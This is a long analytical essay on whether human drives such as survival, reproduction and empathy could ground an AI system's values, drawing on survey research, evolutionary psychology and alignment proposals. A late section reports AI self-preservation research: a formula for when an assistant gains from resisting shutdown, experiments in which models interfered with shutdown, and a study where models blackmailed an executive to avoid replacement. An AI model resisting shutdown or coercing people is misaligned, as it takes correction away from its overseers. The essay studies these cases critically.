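The entries under empathy are approximate, because wanting company is different from caring how somebody else feels. *The Moral Development of the Child* separates the two. It adds to Maslow's hierarchy a need to give affection to people such as the weak and the very young, distinct from the need to belong to a group.

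Reproduction can be divided too. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* used questionnaires to test a proposed list of evolved motives, and the results suggested that attracting partners is a separate motive, between lust and long-term love. The number of basic drives therefore depends partly on how finely a researcher divides them, and there is no special reason to settle on four.

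### What people in many countries say

Much of the recent cross-cultural evidence comes from the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire built on the same evolutionary reasoning as Kenrick's pyramid. It covers self-protection, avoiding disease, affiliation, status, finding a partner, keeping a partner and caring for kin. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me" on a scale from 1 to 7.

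Ko and colleagues analysed answers from 7,296 people (average age 24) in 27 countries. In every country, family care scored higher than finding a partner. The overall gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Men scored higher than women on finding a partner and lower on family care, but by no more than about a third of a standard deviation in either case. Even single people rated family care well above finding a partner.

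Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, later amended the article, so it is safer to take detailed figures from the larger data set that followed. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, published answers from 15,915 people. In the 32 countries surveyed before the COVID-19 pandemic, the average scores were:

| Motive | Average score (1 to 7) |
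|---|---|
| Keeping a partner (people in relationships only) | 5.69 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 |
| Caring for one's children (parents only) | 5.37 |
| Belonging to a group | 4.98 |
| Status | 4.60 |
| Self-protection | 4.59 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 |
| Finding a partner | 3.41 |

Countries differed much more on some motives than on others. Average scores for family care ran from 5.13 in Hong Kong to 6.39 in Senegal, while those for status ran from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal. A system that gave status the same weight everywhere would therefore suit some countries poorly, even though people in all of them care about status to some extent.

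The pandemic was a natural test of whether these priorities are stable. *Family still matters* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) compared answers from before the pandemic and during its first year in 19 countries. The score for avoiding disease rose from 4.04 to 4.70, the largest change for any motive. The score for family care hardly changed and generally stayed above the score for avoiding disease. So a threat can make a motive much more urgent without putting it first in people's stated priorities. Different people answered in each wave, so the data cannot show how any individual changed.

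Schwartz's surveys also found that people in different countries rank values in a fairly similar order. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries with teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, so its high ranking agrees with the results on family care. The high ranking of self-direction suggests a gap in the council's list, which doesn't include people running their own lives.

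In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of dominance. In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a program that counts moral words to extend the search to 256 societies, and again found most of the seven in most societies.

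The anthropological records cover many small societies that online questionnaires never reach, but they are evidence of what people morally approve of and only indirect evidence of their drives. A society may praise bravery because most people are inclined to run away. Researchers also did not find all seven kinds of cooperation in the records of every society, and societies that agree each kind is good may still disagree about which takes priority. Two villages may both approve of helping kin and dividing things fairly, but disagree about a mayor who gives his nephew a job.

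### What surveys of motives leave out

The Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire, has no scale for meaning, hunger or concern about strangers, so its results cannot show whether these drives are basic. It measures how much parents care about protecting and providing for their children, but not how much people want to have children.

Open questions have a different weakness. They can understate important needs, because people forget what they never have to worry about. *The typicality effect in basic needs* reports that when people listed basic needs freely, air ranked seventh and sleep ninth. When a nationally representative sample judged how well each item fitted the idea of a basic need, air and sleep came second and third.

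The order of motives also depends on what people are asked. In a study of 565 people described by Ko and colleagues, family motives were much more relevant than finding a partner when people imagined pursuing meaning, but the two were equally relevant when they imagined pursuing pleasure. If the council wants to know what is most important on reflection, it has to say what the residents should reflect on.

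Some people may also say they love their families because they know that is the expected answer. Ko and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they give good reasons to doubt that it explains the whole pattern. The participants were anonymous, and the result was similar when 3,214 adults had to rank their goals, which prevents anyone from rating everything highly. Still, those adults came from a population interested in life coaching, and their average age was 47. The international samples have the opposite bias, because they contain many students and probably too few poor people. Researchers recruited whoever they could reach, and one country's pre-pandemic sample had only 84 people.

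Finally, even honest answers cannot show that a motive is inborn. Parents everywhere have to keep helpless children alive, and societies that failed to teach this would not last long. Teaching alone could therefore make family care a common motive everywhere. Showing that it is inborn requires other evidence, such as Panksepp's work on animals.

### The claim that there is only one drive

Some writers think all these lists are too long. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people have a restless desire for power that ends only in death. In a modern version of this view, power means access to resources and security. Natural selection favoured ancestors who gained and kept it, so friendship, competence and even generosity are ways of getting power. Others hold that the one basic drive is for *inclusive fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction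 of relatives. If either view were true, the council could replace its four drives with one.

The argument from evolution confuses the cause of a motive with its aim. Natural selection may explain why a father loves his daughter, since children whose parents cared for them were more likely to survive. It does not follow that he loves her in order to spread his genes, which he may not even know about. Ko and colleagues similarly note that people can report fairly well what preoccupies them but are unlikely to be able to report the ultimate evolutionary reason for it. A man can say that he spends hours worrying about his rank at work without knowing whether such worries once helped men find partners.

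There are also reasons to expect that evolution produced several motives. Ko and colleagues point out that cooperating successfully with a friend, a partner and a child probably requires different strategies. Time and energy are limited, so a parent who looks for new partners has less of both for the children. An animal couldn't work out how every choice would affect its descendants quickly enough to survive, whereas hunger prompts it to eat without that calculation.

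The survey data fit this picture better than they fit a single drive. During the pandemic, concern for one's own children rose, while interest in status and in finding a partner fell slightly. Pick and colleagues also found that people who cared more about their families tended to be slightly more satisfied with their lives, while those more concerned with finding a partner tended to be slightly less satisfied. Someone who believes in a single drive for power can reply that people pursued power by different means when circumstances changed. That reply is hard to refute, but it could explain the opposite result just as easily. Explaining fights by an instinct of pugnacity has the same defect.

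Money and influence help with almost any goal, so people with very different aims will plausibly all want some power. This is instrumental convergence applied to humans, and it means power can be widely useful without being what everybody ultimately wants. Schwartz and Bardi found that people rated power among their least important values, which fits this view, although people who love power may not want to admit it.

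### How the four drives fare

Survival has the strongest claim to be inborn and urgent, but it covers several drives. Hunger, fear of attackers and disgust at disease respond to different dangers, and a person can feel any of them without wanting to live as long as possible. In the surveys, people on reflection rated self-protection and avoiding disease below family care. The questions may partly explain this, because someone in a safe town has little reason to agree that she thinks about dangerous people.

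"Reproduction" is a poor name for what the evidence supports. Caring for family ranks very high in every country surveyed and by more than one method. Finding a partner ranks low when people state what is important to them, and none of these surveys measured how much people want children. A council that took the label literally might set its system a target for births, even though its residents had mostly said they care about the relatives they already have.

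Concern for other people appears in some form on all six lists, which makes empathy a reasonable candidate if it means care for those close by. Support is weaker for care that extends to strangers. Schwartz's universalism includes it, and people rate universalism highly, but they can endorse a principle without having an inborn disposition to feel for someone on the other side of the world.

Meaning has the weakest support as a basic drive. None of the six lists includes it as a separate entry, and Schwartz considered it and left it out. The support is weak partly because most of these researchers never looked for it, so the search for meaning may still turn out to be common and important. For now, the council could defend including meaning as something many residents value on reflection, but not as an established drive that all humans share.

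Premise 2 is therefore much safer if it means only that humans share a number of drives, rather than that these four are the basic ones. There is a good case for adding autonomy and status, and a system that pursued only the four would have a reason to sacrifice either. Most residents would probably welcome autonomy on the list. Status is harder, because when one resident rises in rank, another usually falls. The council may well decide not to promote status, and it would then need to choose among drives by something other than how basic they are.

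## Survival and reproduction

Survival has a claim to priority regardless of how strongly anyone feels about it, because the residents have to be alive to enjoy autonomy, status or anything else the council might promote. But "survival" can mean the survival of a patient, a family, a town or humanity, and a plan that protects one may sacrifice another.

### Whose survival?

A doctor at the clinic tries to keep a *person* alive. A farmer who hopes his great-grandchildren will work his fields cares about a *lineage*. Other residents want a *group* to last, such as the town itself or the few hundred people who still speak its dialect. An astronomer who tracks asteroids helps protect the *species*.

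People can live long lives while their family line, their town or humanity dies out. A woman without children may live to a hundred, but her line ends with her. If all of a town's young people moved to the capital and raised large families there, everyone might live longer and every lineage might prosper while the town emptied. If nobody had another child, everyone now alive could die of old age, and humanity would be extinct in about 120 years. A system that counted only the deaths it prevented among living people would record that outcome as a success.

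Counting only the survival of the species is dangerous in the opposite way. A few thousand of the roughly eight billion people alive might be enough to keep humanity going. A system with this objective could accept a plan that killed a million people if it lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, because the deaths would not count.

### Five conditions for human existence

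Hou and Green start from groups, above all the species. Their five foundational values are survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth, each derived from what humanity needs to go on existing. People need food, shelter and protection from disasters. They age and die, so humanity also needs new generations and an environment that can support them. Children cannot raise themselves, so people need a society. Experts die, and humans lack the detailed instincts of other animals, so each generation has to educate the next. People's beliefs also have to be true enough for them to survive, since a community that taught its children to eat poisonous berries would not last.

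Reproduction is on this list because the species cannot continue without it, but no particular person has to have children. People also don't have to feel a drive towards education or truth. Hou and Green rely on needs rather than drives, so their proposal does not depend on psychologists agreeing on a list of drives.

Hou and Green considered a shorter list, since each value depends on the others and one might be enough. They kept five because surviving today and surviving for a thousand years are very different tasks. The council could not apply the list directly, so Hou and Green expect organisations to turn it into intermediate principles and then into rules for particular situations. For instance, an instruction to be harmless would mean not threatening any of the five values.

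The published principles of Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce were sorted under the five headings as evidence that people already accept these values. None of the principles covered education, and only OpenAI's and Salesforce's covered long-term existence. The sorting was generous, since Salesforce's commitment to "customer success" was placed under society. Almost any company's principles would fit somewhere under headings that broad, so this is weak evidence that companies hold these values.

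### Is it contradictory to value extinction?

Hou and Green also offer a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that supports a claim by deriving an absurdity from its opposite. For survival, the steps are:

1. Humans are the only organisms known to be capable of moral evaluation.
2. If humans go extinct, valuing ends.
3. So anyone who values human extinction values the end of valuing.
4. Valuing the end of valuing is a contradiction.
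5. So humans should value their survival.

The other four values follow from the same argument. If people sought complete isolation, failed to raise the next generation or sought false beliefs about practical matters, humans would die out and no one would be left to value anything.

Step 2 requires humans to be the only valuers there will ever be, which step 1 doesn't establish. If a machine became capable of moral evaluation, valuing could continue without people. Hou and Green allow that a conscious AI might be a source of moral value, but insist that this must not undercut the moral value of humans. Most people would agree, but the argument doesn't support that claim. The argument is weakest where people would most need it, because a machine that regarded itself as a valuer could accept every step and still see no contradiction in human extinction.

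Step 4 is doubtful even if humans are alone. People often value things that will end their valuing. A tired man looks forward to a dreamless sleep in which he will want nothing, and a charity founded to eradicate a disease works towards the day when it will have no purpose. This is not a contradiction, because the valuing happens before it ends. The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out. Most people find this view appalling, but it is coherent.

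The argument has another gap before step 5. Even if valuing extinction were contradictory, people could still be indifferent to survival. A resident who doesn't care what happens in a thousand years is not seeking extinction, just as a resident who has no interest in the truth about distant galaxies is not seeking falsehood about them.

### From a precondition to something of value

The remaining, simpler point is that people must exist to value anything. A cinema needs electricity to show films, but nobody runs it for the sake of the electricity, and ten times as much would not improve the films. A precondition matters because of what it makes possible, and usually only up to the amount required. By this reasoning, survival is important because people's lives contain friendship, music and work they care about. That is a good reason to prevent extinction, but not to make the population as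 large as possible or every life as long as possible.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further, arguing that humanity must exist because morality would disappear from the universe without it. He considered this requirement prior to Immanuel Kant's moral law, which, as Hou and Green explain, tells people how to act but assumes that people exist.

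Jonas defended this requirement by arguing that living things have purposes, that a world containing purposes is better than one without them, and that beings who can take responsibility are responsible for ensuring that such beings continue to exist. He accepted that one can think of humanity coming to an end without contradicting oneself. His argument will attract people who already think a universe with people in it is better than an empty one, but those who doubt this will question the second step, which moves from the fact that living things have purposes to the judgement that this is good. Jonas therefore gives the council a more honest basis than the reductio, but he asks it to accept a large claim about value at the outset.

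### A rescue, a refusal and a comfortable bunker

Suppose a woman dies running into a burning house to save a neighbour's children. A system that protected each person's survival above everything else would have stopped her. Hou and Green's values do not require stopping her, because they apply to groups. But if she had gone in to save an old man with no family, her death would have done nothing for the species, and most people would admire her just as much.

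A patient at the clinic declines an operation that would probably give her four more months. The future of humanity does not depend on her choice, so a system following the five values would have no reason to force the operation on her. It would also have no direct reason to object if the surgeon operated without her consent. To protect her decision, the council has to value people's control over their own lives, which is not on Hou and Green's list.

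Confinement is the hardest case. An AI system could move everyone into underground towns, where they would be safe from asteroids, epidemics and war, and forbid them to leave. They would have families, neighbours, good schools and accurate textbooks that explained why they had to stay. All five conditions would hold, perhaps more securely than they do now, yet nearly everyone would call the result a catastrophe.

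Hou and Green also offer a fuller reading, in which the five values are the foundation of human flourishing. That reading would exclude the bunker, but only because of what flourishing adds to survival, which the council would have to specify separately. Jonas anticipated the problem by requiring the permanence of "genuine" human life, but "genuine" would also need to be specified. In the discussion below *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley considers a future in which people become the domesticated animals of a more capable AI, and calls it arguably better than extinction, "but not by much".

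The council could sensibly use humanity's survival as a check and reject any plan that puts it at serious risk. But if survival were the system's goal, the system would have no reason to prefer people living freely in a town to people confined in a well-run bunker.

### Why people do not maximise their descendants

Reproduction looks like the aim that evolution should have made strongest, because genes that lead to more descendants become more common. An individual's inclusive fitness also depends on how it affects the reproduction of relatives, who carry many of the same genes. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) describes *kin selection* as operating when the giver and receiver of help are genetic relatives.

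In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping a relative will tend to spread. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rB > C

where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals, *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Suppose that a woman has one child fewer than she would have had, because she is helping her sister to raise three more. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1. A gene that inclined people to give such help would tend to spread.

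The woman may simply love her sister and enjoy her nieces' company. Her affection is an *adaptation*, a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments.

In modern life, what people want is clearly different from what raises their fitness. People who use contraception satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to children, while avoiding having children. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two, although most families have more food and better medicine than their ancestors did. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible could donate to a sperm bank, and other people would raise the children at their own expense. Few men donate for this purpose. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a donor with at least 550 children to stop donating, and the case was unusual enough to make news around the world.

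Low birth rates do not by themselves prove that people are indifferent to having descendants. In many rich countries, people say they would like more children than they have, and cite housing costs or the lack of a partner. Parents might also have fewer children to give each a better chance. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this second explanation in 2012 with several generations of Swedish families. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but having few children still led to fewer descendants in the long run. The parents probably wanted a few children who would do well, rather than as many descendants as possible.

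### Stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen explains how evolution produced creatures with so many aims other than fitness. Natural selection eliminates organisms that make fatal mistakes, so an animal that can reject a bad option before that option kills it has a great advantage. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a *vicarious selector*, a term he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it stands in for natural selection by stopping the harmful action before the animal dies.

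Evolution added more selectors over time, and many of the later ones act further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can picture the pain will walk around the bush. In humans, feelings, beliefs and social norms also help people avoid dangers that are years away. Heylighen stresses that nothing in the organism combines the selectors into a single fitness score. They respond to different things and often conflict. For example, a hungry man eats freely and then remembers his diet once he is full. Heylighen regards this as an advantage, because each selector keeps the others from being taken to extremes.

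Like any proxy, a selector can go wrong. For example, some sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen replies that natural selection eventually weeds out organisms that make such a mistake systematically, but this takes many generations. The contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, so selection has had almost no time to act on its use. By the standard of fitness, using the pill is a systematic error, yet most people who use it are glad they can.

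A system built to promote biological reproduction would therefore work against the residents. It would have reason to remove contraceptives from the pharmacy and encourage men to donate sperm. Sexual desire, affection and parental love are much better candidates for what the council should care about than the reproductive fitness that explains why they evolved.

### Dearnaley's definition of human values

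Dearnaley explicitly defines human values as the evolved preferences about outcomes that humans have as social animals. In his proposal, the AI serves those preferences and is not instructed to increase anyone's number of descendants. His examples of what people prefer include flowers, parks, a temperature of around 75°F, truth, beauty and freedom within certain limits. Some of these preferences serve the individual and close relatives, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are evolved compromises that let people live together, such as the sense that most of the money belongs to somebody else.

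The definition gives the AI only a *partial ordering* of outcomes, which means that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose the council builds a park in outcome A and a larger library in outcome B, and everyone is dead in outcome C. Evolved moral intuitions clearly rank both A and B above C, but they may not rank A against B.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so that a system can compare any two. It is compatible with the partial ordering if it never reverses a ranking that the ordering contains:

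if people's evolved intuitions rank x above y, then U(x) > U(y)

Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, ignoring ties. Two of these rankings, A–B–C and B–A–C, are compatible, and the other four place universal death above a park or a library. With millions of possible outcomes, a vast number of compatible rankings would remain. Dearnaley accepts this. He thinks that different societies can balance individual rights and group cohesion differently without departing from human nature, and that designers will still have many choices to make.

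So his definition is most useful for ruling out very bad plans. He admits that evolutionary psychology is far from mature, and that much of it consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test. He offers the definition as a target for research, most of which would be done by capable and nearly aligned AI systems, and hopes that present knowledge is enough to show that the AI should not kill everyone.

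### Sugar, tribalism and the role of genes

Some adaptations, even clear ones, now harm the people who have them. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce, but it can lead to diabetes where sweet food is easy to buy. Dearnaley expects an AI to consider whether it should serve the taste people have, the taste they would have if they had evolved for modern life, or something in between. The AI might instead improve the drugs that reduce appetite.

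Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology does not settle the question, and looks at what people already do. They usually leave one another alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels and social pressure as the danger grows. Most people approve of this, because they like sugar but do not want to die from it. Where an adaptation does serious harm and there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer together and were more evolved. Most of that comes from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal his definition was meant to replace. When a reader objected that the two were continuous, Dearnaley agreed that his title had oversimplified and that he was keeping a smaller version of CEV. This is reasonable, but it means that reflection, starting from the adaptations, decides many of the cases in which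 people most need guidance.

Another reader raised a more serious objection. Humans also evolved ambition, tribal loyalty and a concern for rank, and an AI that learned its values from evolutionary psychology might learn those too. The reader argued that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Heylighen's account lends some support to this objection because he traces human competition for wealth, power and status to the same instinct that produces pecking orders in other animals.

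Dearnaley answered that the tribe now has to include the whole species and its pets. Billions of people trade with one another, and some of them belong to nuclear-armed alliances, so treating a small group as the tribe has become maladaptive. The reader replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying one another now. Dearnaley's advice is good, but it does not follow from his definition. If human values are the adaptations people have, tribal loyalty is one of them, however badly it suits the modern world. He can exclude it only by appealing to what people would want on reflection, as he does with sugar.

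The two also disagreed about how far genes fix values. Dearnaley holds that people share most of their moral intuitions because they share most of the relevant genes. The reader pointed out that people who share most of their genes still have different blood groups, and might similarly differ in moral outlook. He thought political disagreements look more like an even split than a consensus with a few exceptions. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority share. He also allowed that an adaptation can depend on upbringing, so people who grew up in a threatened society might value cohesion more. He had not decided what to do if a few per cent of people had different values because of different genes.

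Twin studies offer some evidence, but it is easy to misread. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of these studies and found an average heritability of 49 per cent across thousands of human traits. Heritability measures how much genetic differences account for the differences between people, not how much genes determine what people have in common. Genes are the reason nearly everyone is born with two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one. So a value could be universal and strongly genetic without showing up in these studies. Where people's values differ for partly genetic reasons, the reader's objection is stronger, because both sides of an argument about the town's budget may be expressing human nature.

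### Survival at the base of a machine's mind

These difficulties arise when the drives are treated as the AI's target. If they are treated as motives instead, designers would give the AI an inner structure modelled on the human one. Castiglione Ferrari argues that human psychology rests on *survival egoism*, a tendency to put one's own existence before everything else. Its deepest layer protects the person's body, mind and genetic line. Higher layers extend protection to family and close friends, then to acquaintances, the city, the country and eventually humanity. People help those in the higher layers because doing so is useful to them in some way, even if only emotionally.

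He applies the theory to two apparent exceptions. He argues that a parent who dies for a child is acting for genetic survival, which usually outweighs personal survival, and that a person who dies by suicide is trying to protect the mind by sacrificing the body. The second explanation stretches "survival" to include ending one's life, and it is hard to imagine what behaviour a theory this flexible would exclude.

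Despite his paper's title, Castiglione Ferrari does not want the machine to put its own survival first. He thinks people fear extinction by AI because they imagine it reasoning as they might. He would copy the layered structure but replace survival at the bottom with something else, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or a concern for humanity. He hopes the machine would then experience this principle as part of what it is and not wish to escape it.

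He acknowledges that this assumes his account of the human mind is roughly right and that somebody can reproduce its structure in a machine, which nobody yet knows how to do. He also accepts that a malicious designer could use an unethical principle as its foundation and create something more dangerous than before. His only answer is that the machine does not exist yet and its builders can still choose well.

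He also considers a machine clever enough to rewrite its own foundation, and argues that it would refuse to, because a radical change would amount to the death of its present self. But he has just removed self-preservation from the foundation, so it is unclear why the machine would mind. If it did, and refused to let anyone change its deepest principle, the council would meet the same refusal when it discovered that it had chosen the wrong one.

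### Can a machine want to survive?

Heylighen thinks such worries are misplaced for language models. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy or die, so evolution gave it a drive to keep doing so. A language model does nothing between prompts. If the power failed, the model would not try to restore it, because the data centre's staff do that. Developers and users select models for being useful, which he thinks makes the models more likely to flatter people than to dominate them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in the forum essay *The Selfish Machine*, similarly says that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

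Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, according to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine*. Under Hamilton's rule, kinship would give such systems no reason to help people at any cost to themselves, because people and machines have no genes in common and their relatedness, *r*, is therefore zero. Brendan Kelter also thinks AI behaviour is subject to selection. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* reports his argument that AI systems will tend to behave less beneficently towards humans as they spread and gain more influence over the shared environment.

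For now, developers decide which models to train and customers decide which to keep, so Heylighen is right that the main pressure is towards usefulness. But selecting for usefulness can also favour persistence. If the council tries several scheduling systems and keeps the one the staff can least manage without, it has selected for being hard to remove, even if none of the systems has a drive to survive.

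According to the argument for instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed, a system could also have reasons to stay in operation without any evolution. The essay *There is only one goal or drive* uses an assistant that manages someone's diary. Suppose that such a system expects 95 per cent of appointments to go smoothly if it stays on, and 60 per cent if the council replaces it. If it cares only about appointments, it has a reason to prevent the replacement:

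resist if P(success | on) − P(success | off) > cost of resisting

Here the difference is 0.35. If the system's objective includes a penalty greater than 0.35 for interfering with a shutdown, the system does better by letting the council switch it off. The designers then have to make sure that the system really has that objective, and that the penalty is large enough when more than appointments is at stake.

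Heylighen objects that nobody could build the single-minded planner this argument describes. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No machine can search through all of these for the one that best serves its goal. Language models avoid this search by selecting plausible next steps, and they learn what is plausible from human writing, including the values it expresses. Heylighen concludes that a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material.

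The numbers are right, but they are not enough to support Heylighen's conclusion. Chess programs cannot search every sequence of moves either, but they still protect their queens because a player without a queen usually loses. A system could similarly learn the rule of thumb that its tasks tend to fail when somebody switches it off, without working out every possible future.

Human writing is also a doubtful safeguard against an AI resisting shutdown. It contains many people who do not want to die and many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so resistance may be a likely output for a model trained on it. According to Dearnaley, a model trained only to continue human text can imitate many characters, each of which will normally act as if it had a survival instinct. He suspects that models that scheme when they learn they will be replaced are still partly imitating such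 characters. In his view, an aligned system may protect itself when that serves people, but its own survival must never be one of its final goals.

### Experiments on self-preservation

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave a self-preservation drive to three agents, one of them based on the language model GPT-4o, and had them play a text adventure. As the danger increased, the agents tended to set ethical considerations aside to survive. This is a reason not to choose survival as a motive, though decisions in a game are only rough evidence about decisions elsewhere.

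Other experiments looked for unprompted self-preserving behaviour. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models simple mathematics problems and told them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, sometimes despite instructions to allow it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same set-up and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the models both to complete the problems and to accept the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that accepting the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade tested more models and found that clearer wording usually reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Resistance tended to increase when the wording suggested that the model would never run again.

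In the same year, Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm. Each model handled email, learned that the firm was about to replace it, and found compromising information about the executive responsible. Many of the models blackmailed the executive in a large share of the runs. Some did so even when the replacement had the same goals as they did, which is hard to explain as a way of achieving those goals. But the story gave the models few other ways to avoid replacement and made the blackmail material easy to find, so they may have been continuing a familiar plot.

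These results show that models released in 2025 sometimes acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, which is what the council would mainly worry about. They do not show that language models have anything like an animal's drive to live, and Heylighen may well be right that they lack one. The remedy depends on the cause. If a model resists in order to finish its task, clearer priorities should help. If it is imitating frightened people and fictional robots, its developers may have to change what it learns about how an AI behaves.

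It is unclear what a machine would be preserving. People can copy an AI, pause it, or merge it with another. Dearnaley notes that it might "die" when a conversation ends, when it switches to another character, or only when its developer retires the model. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that ideas of survival and self-interest break down for such systems because they developed for single, continuous biological lives. He proposes making human flourishing part of what an AI has reason to care about for its own sake. A system in the town that came to regard the residents' welfare as its own would have a strong reason to protect them. If it also believed that nobody else could protect them as well as it could, it would have a reason to stay on after the council had voted to replace it.

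## Empathy and care

The town's system would need something like empathy to care about the residents for their own sake. But people use the word "empathy" for several different things, and some of them would not make the system safer.

### What a torturer lacks

A torturer may *understand* his victim's feelings well enough to know which threat frightens the victim most and when the victim is about to give in. This understanding makes the torturer more dangerous. He may also *share* the feelings a little, and might then look away or have a drink afterwards. But he has no *concern* for the victim, because he does not want what is good for him.

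Gonier and colleagues follow the psychologist Mark Davis in distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling. They treat accurate understanding as the minimum a moral machine needs. It is not enough, because a torturer can also understand what a victim feels. Language models already do well on tests of this understanding. In 2025, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what someone in a described situation probably feels. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. The tests do not measure what a model would do with its understanding.

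Sharing a feeling also differs from concern. Someone distressed by another person's pain can end her own distress by helping or by leaving. Daniel Batson and colleagues used this fact in a 1981 experiment, in which 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some of the women would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. Among those who believed Elaine had very different values and interests from their own, 64 per cent offered to take her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 per cent offered if they could leave. Among those who believed Elaine was like them, most offered in either case, including 91 per cent of those who could leave.

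The women who thought Elaine was unlike them seem mostly to have wanted to relieve their own distress, while those who thought she was like them wanted to relieve hers. The percentages are rough because each group had about eleven women. But the distinction matters for a machine, because a system that merely shared the residents' distress could end its own distress by helping them or by no longer reading their messages.

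### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing people's feelings is a poor guide to what to do for them. He compares this kind of empathy to a spotlight that lights up some people and leaves everyone else in the dark. It favours people who are nearby, similar to oneself and few enough to picture.

One of his main examples is another experiment by Batson's group, from 1995. Participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up the waiting list for a treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those the researchers had asked to listen objectively did so, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

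The evidence that people favour one victim over many is weaker. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

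The preference for similar people has better support. Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues (2010) let football fans take on half of another fan's painful shocks, and the fans did so more often for a supporter of their own team. Only 16 men took part, but Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results on cooperation and also found that people treat members of their own group somewhat better.

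Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning instead of shared feeling, which he objects to as narrow. But the women who showed real concern for Elaine were the ones who thought she resembled them, so concern can be narrow too and needs something to widen it.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning can extend our concern to strangers. A woman who defends her interests to other people has to offer reasons they could accept, and she will then find that the same reasons apply to strangers in her position. Matthew Lindauer, Singer and colleagues tested a similar argument in 2020. They told people that anyone who would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond should also help a distant child, and that evolution explains why the distant child moves us less. This raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need did.

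The reply is good, but reasoning can only widen concern that already exists. A torturer could follow every step of Singer's argument and still keep torturing people. A town that wants a fair waiting list for its clinic would therefore need a system that starts with some concern for people and extends it evenly. If the system shared residents' feelings the way people do, whoever wrote the most moving messages would see the doctor first.

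### Hinton's mother and baby

The best-known proposal for giving an AI such concern is Hinton's. He made it in August 2025 at a conference in Las Vegas, where, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. A smart system that pursues goals will also try to stay alive and to gain more control.
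3. Attempts to keep such a system submissive will fail, because it will find ways around them.
4. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
5. So developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI.

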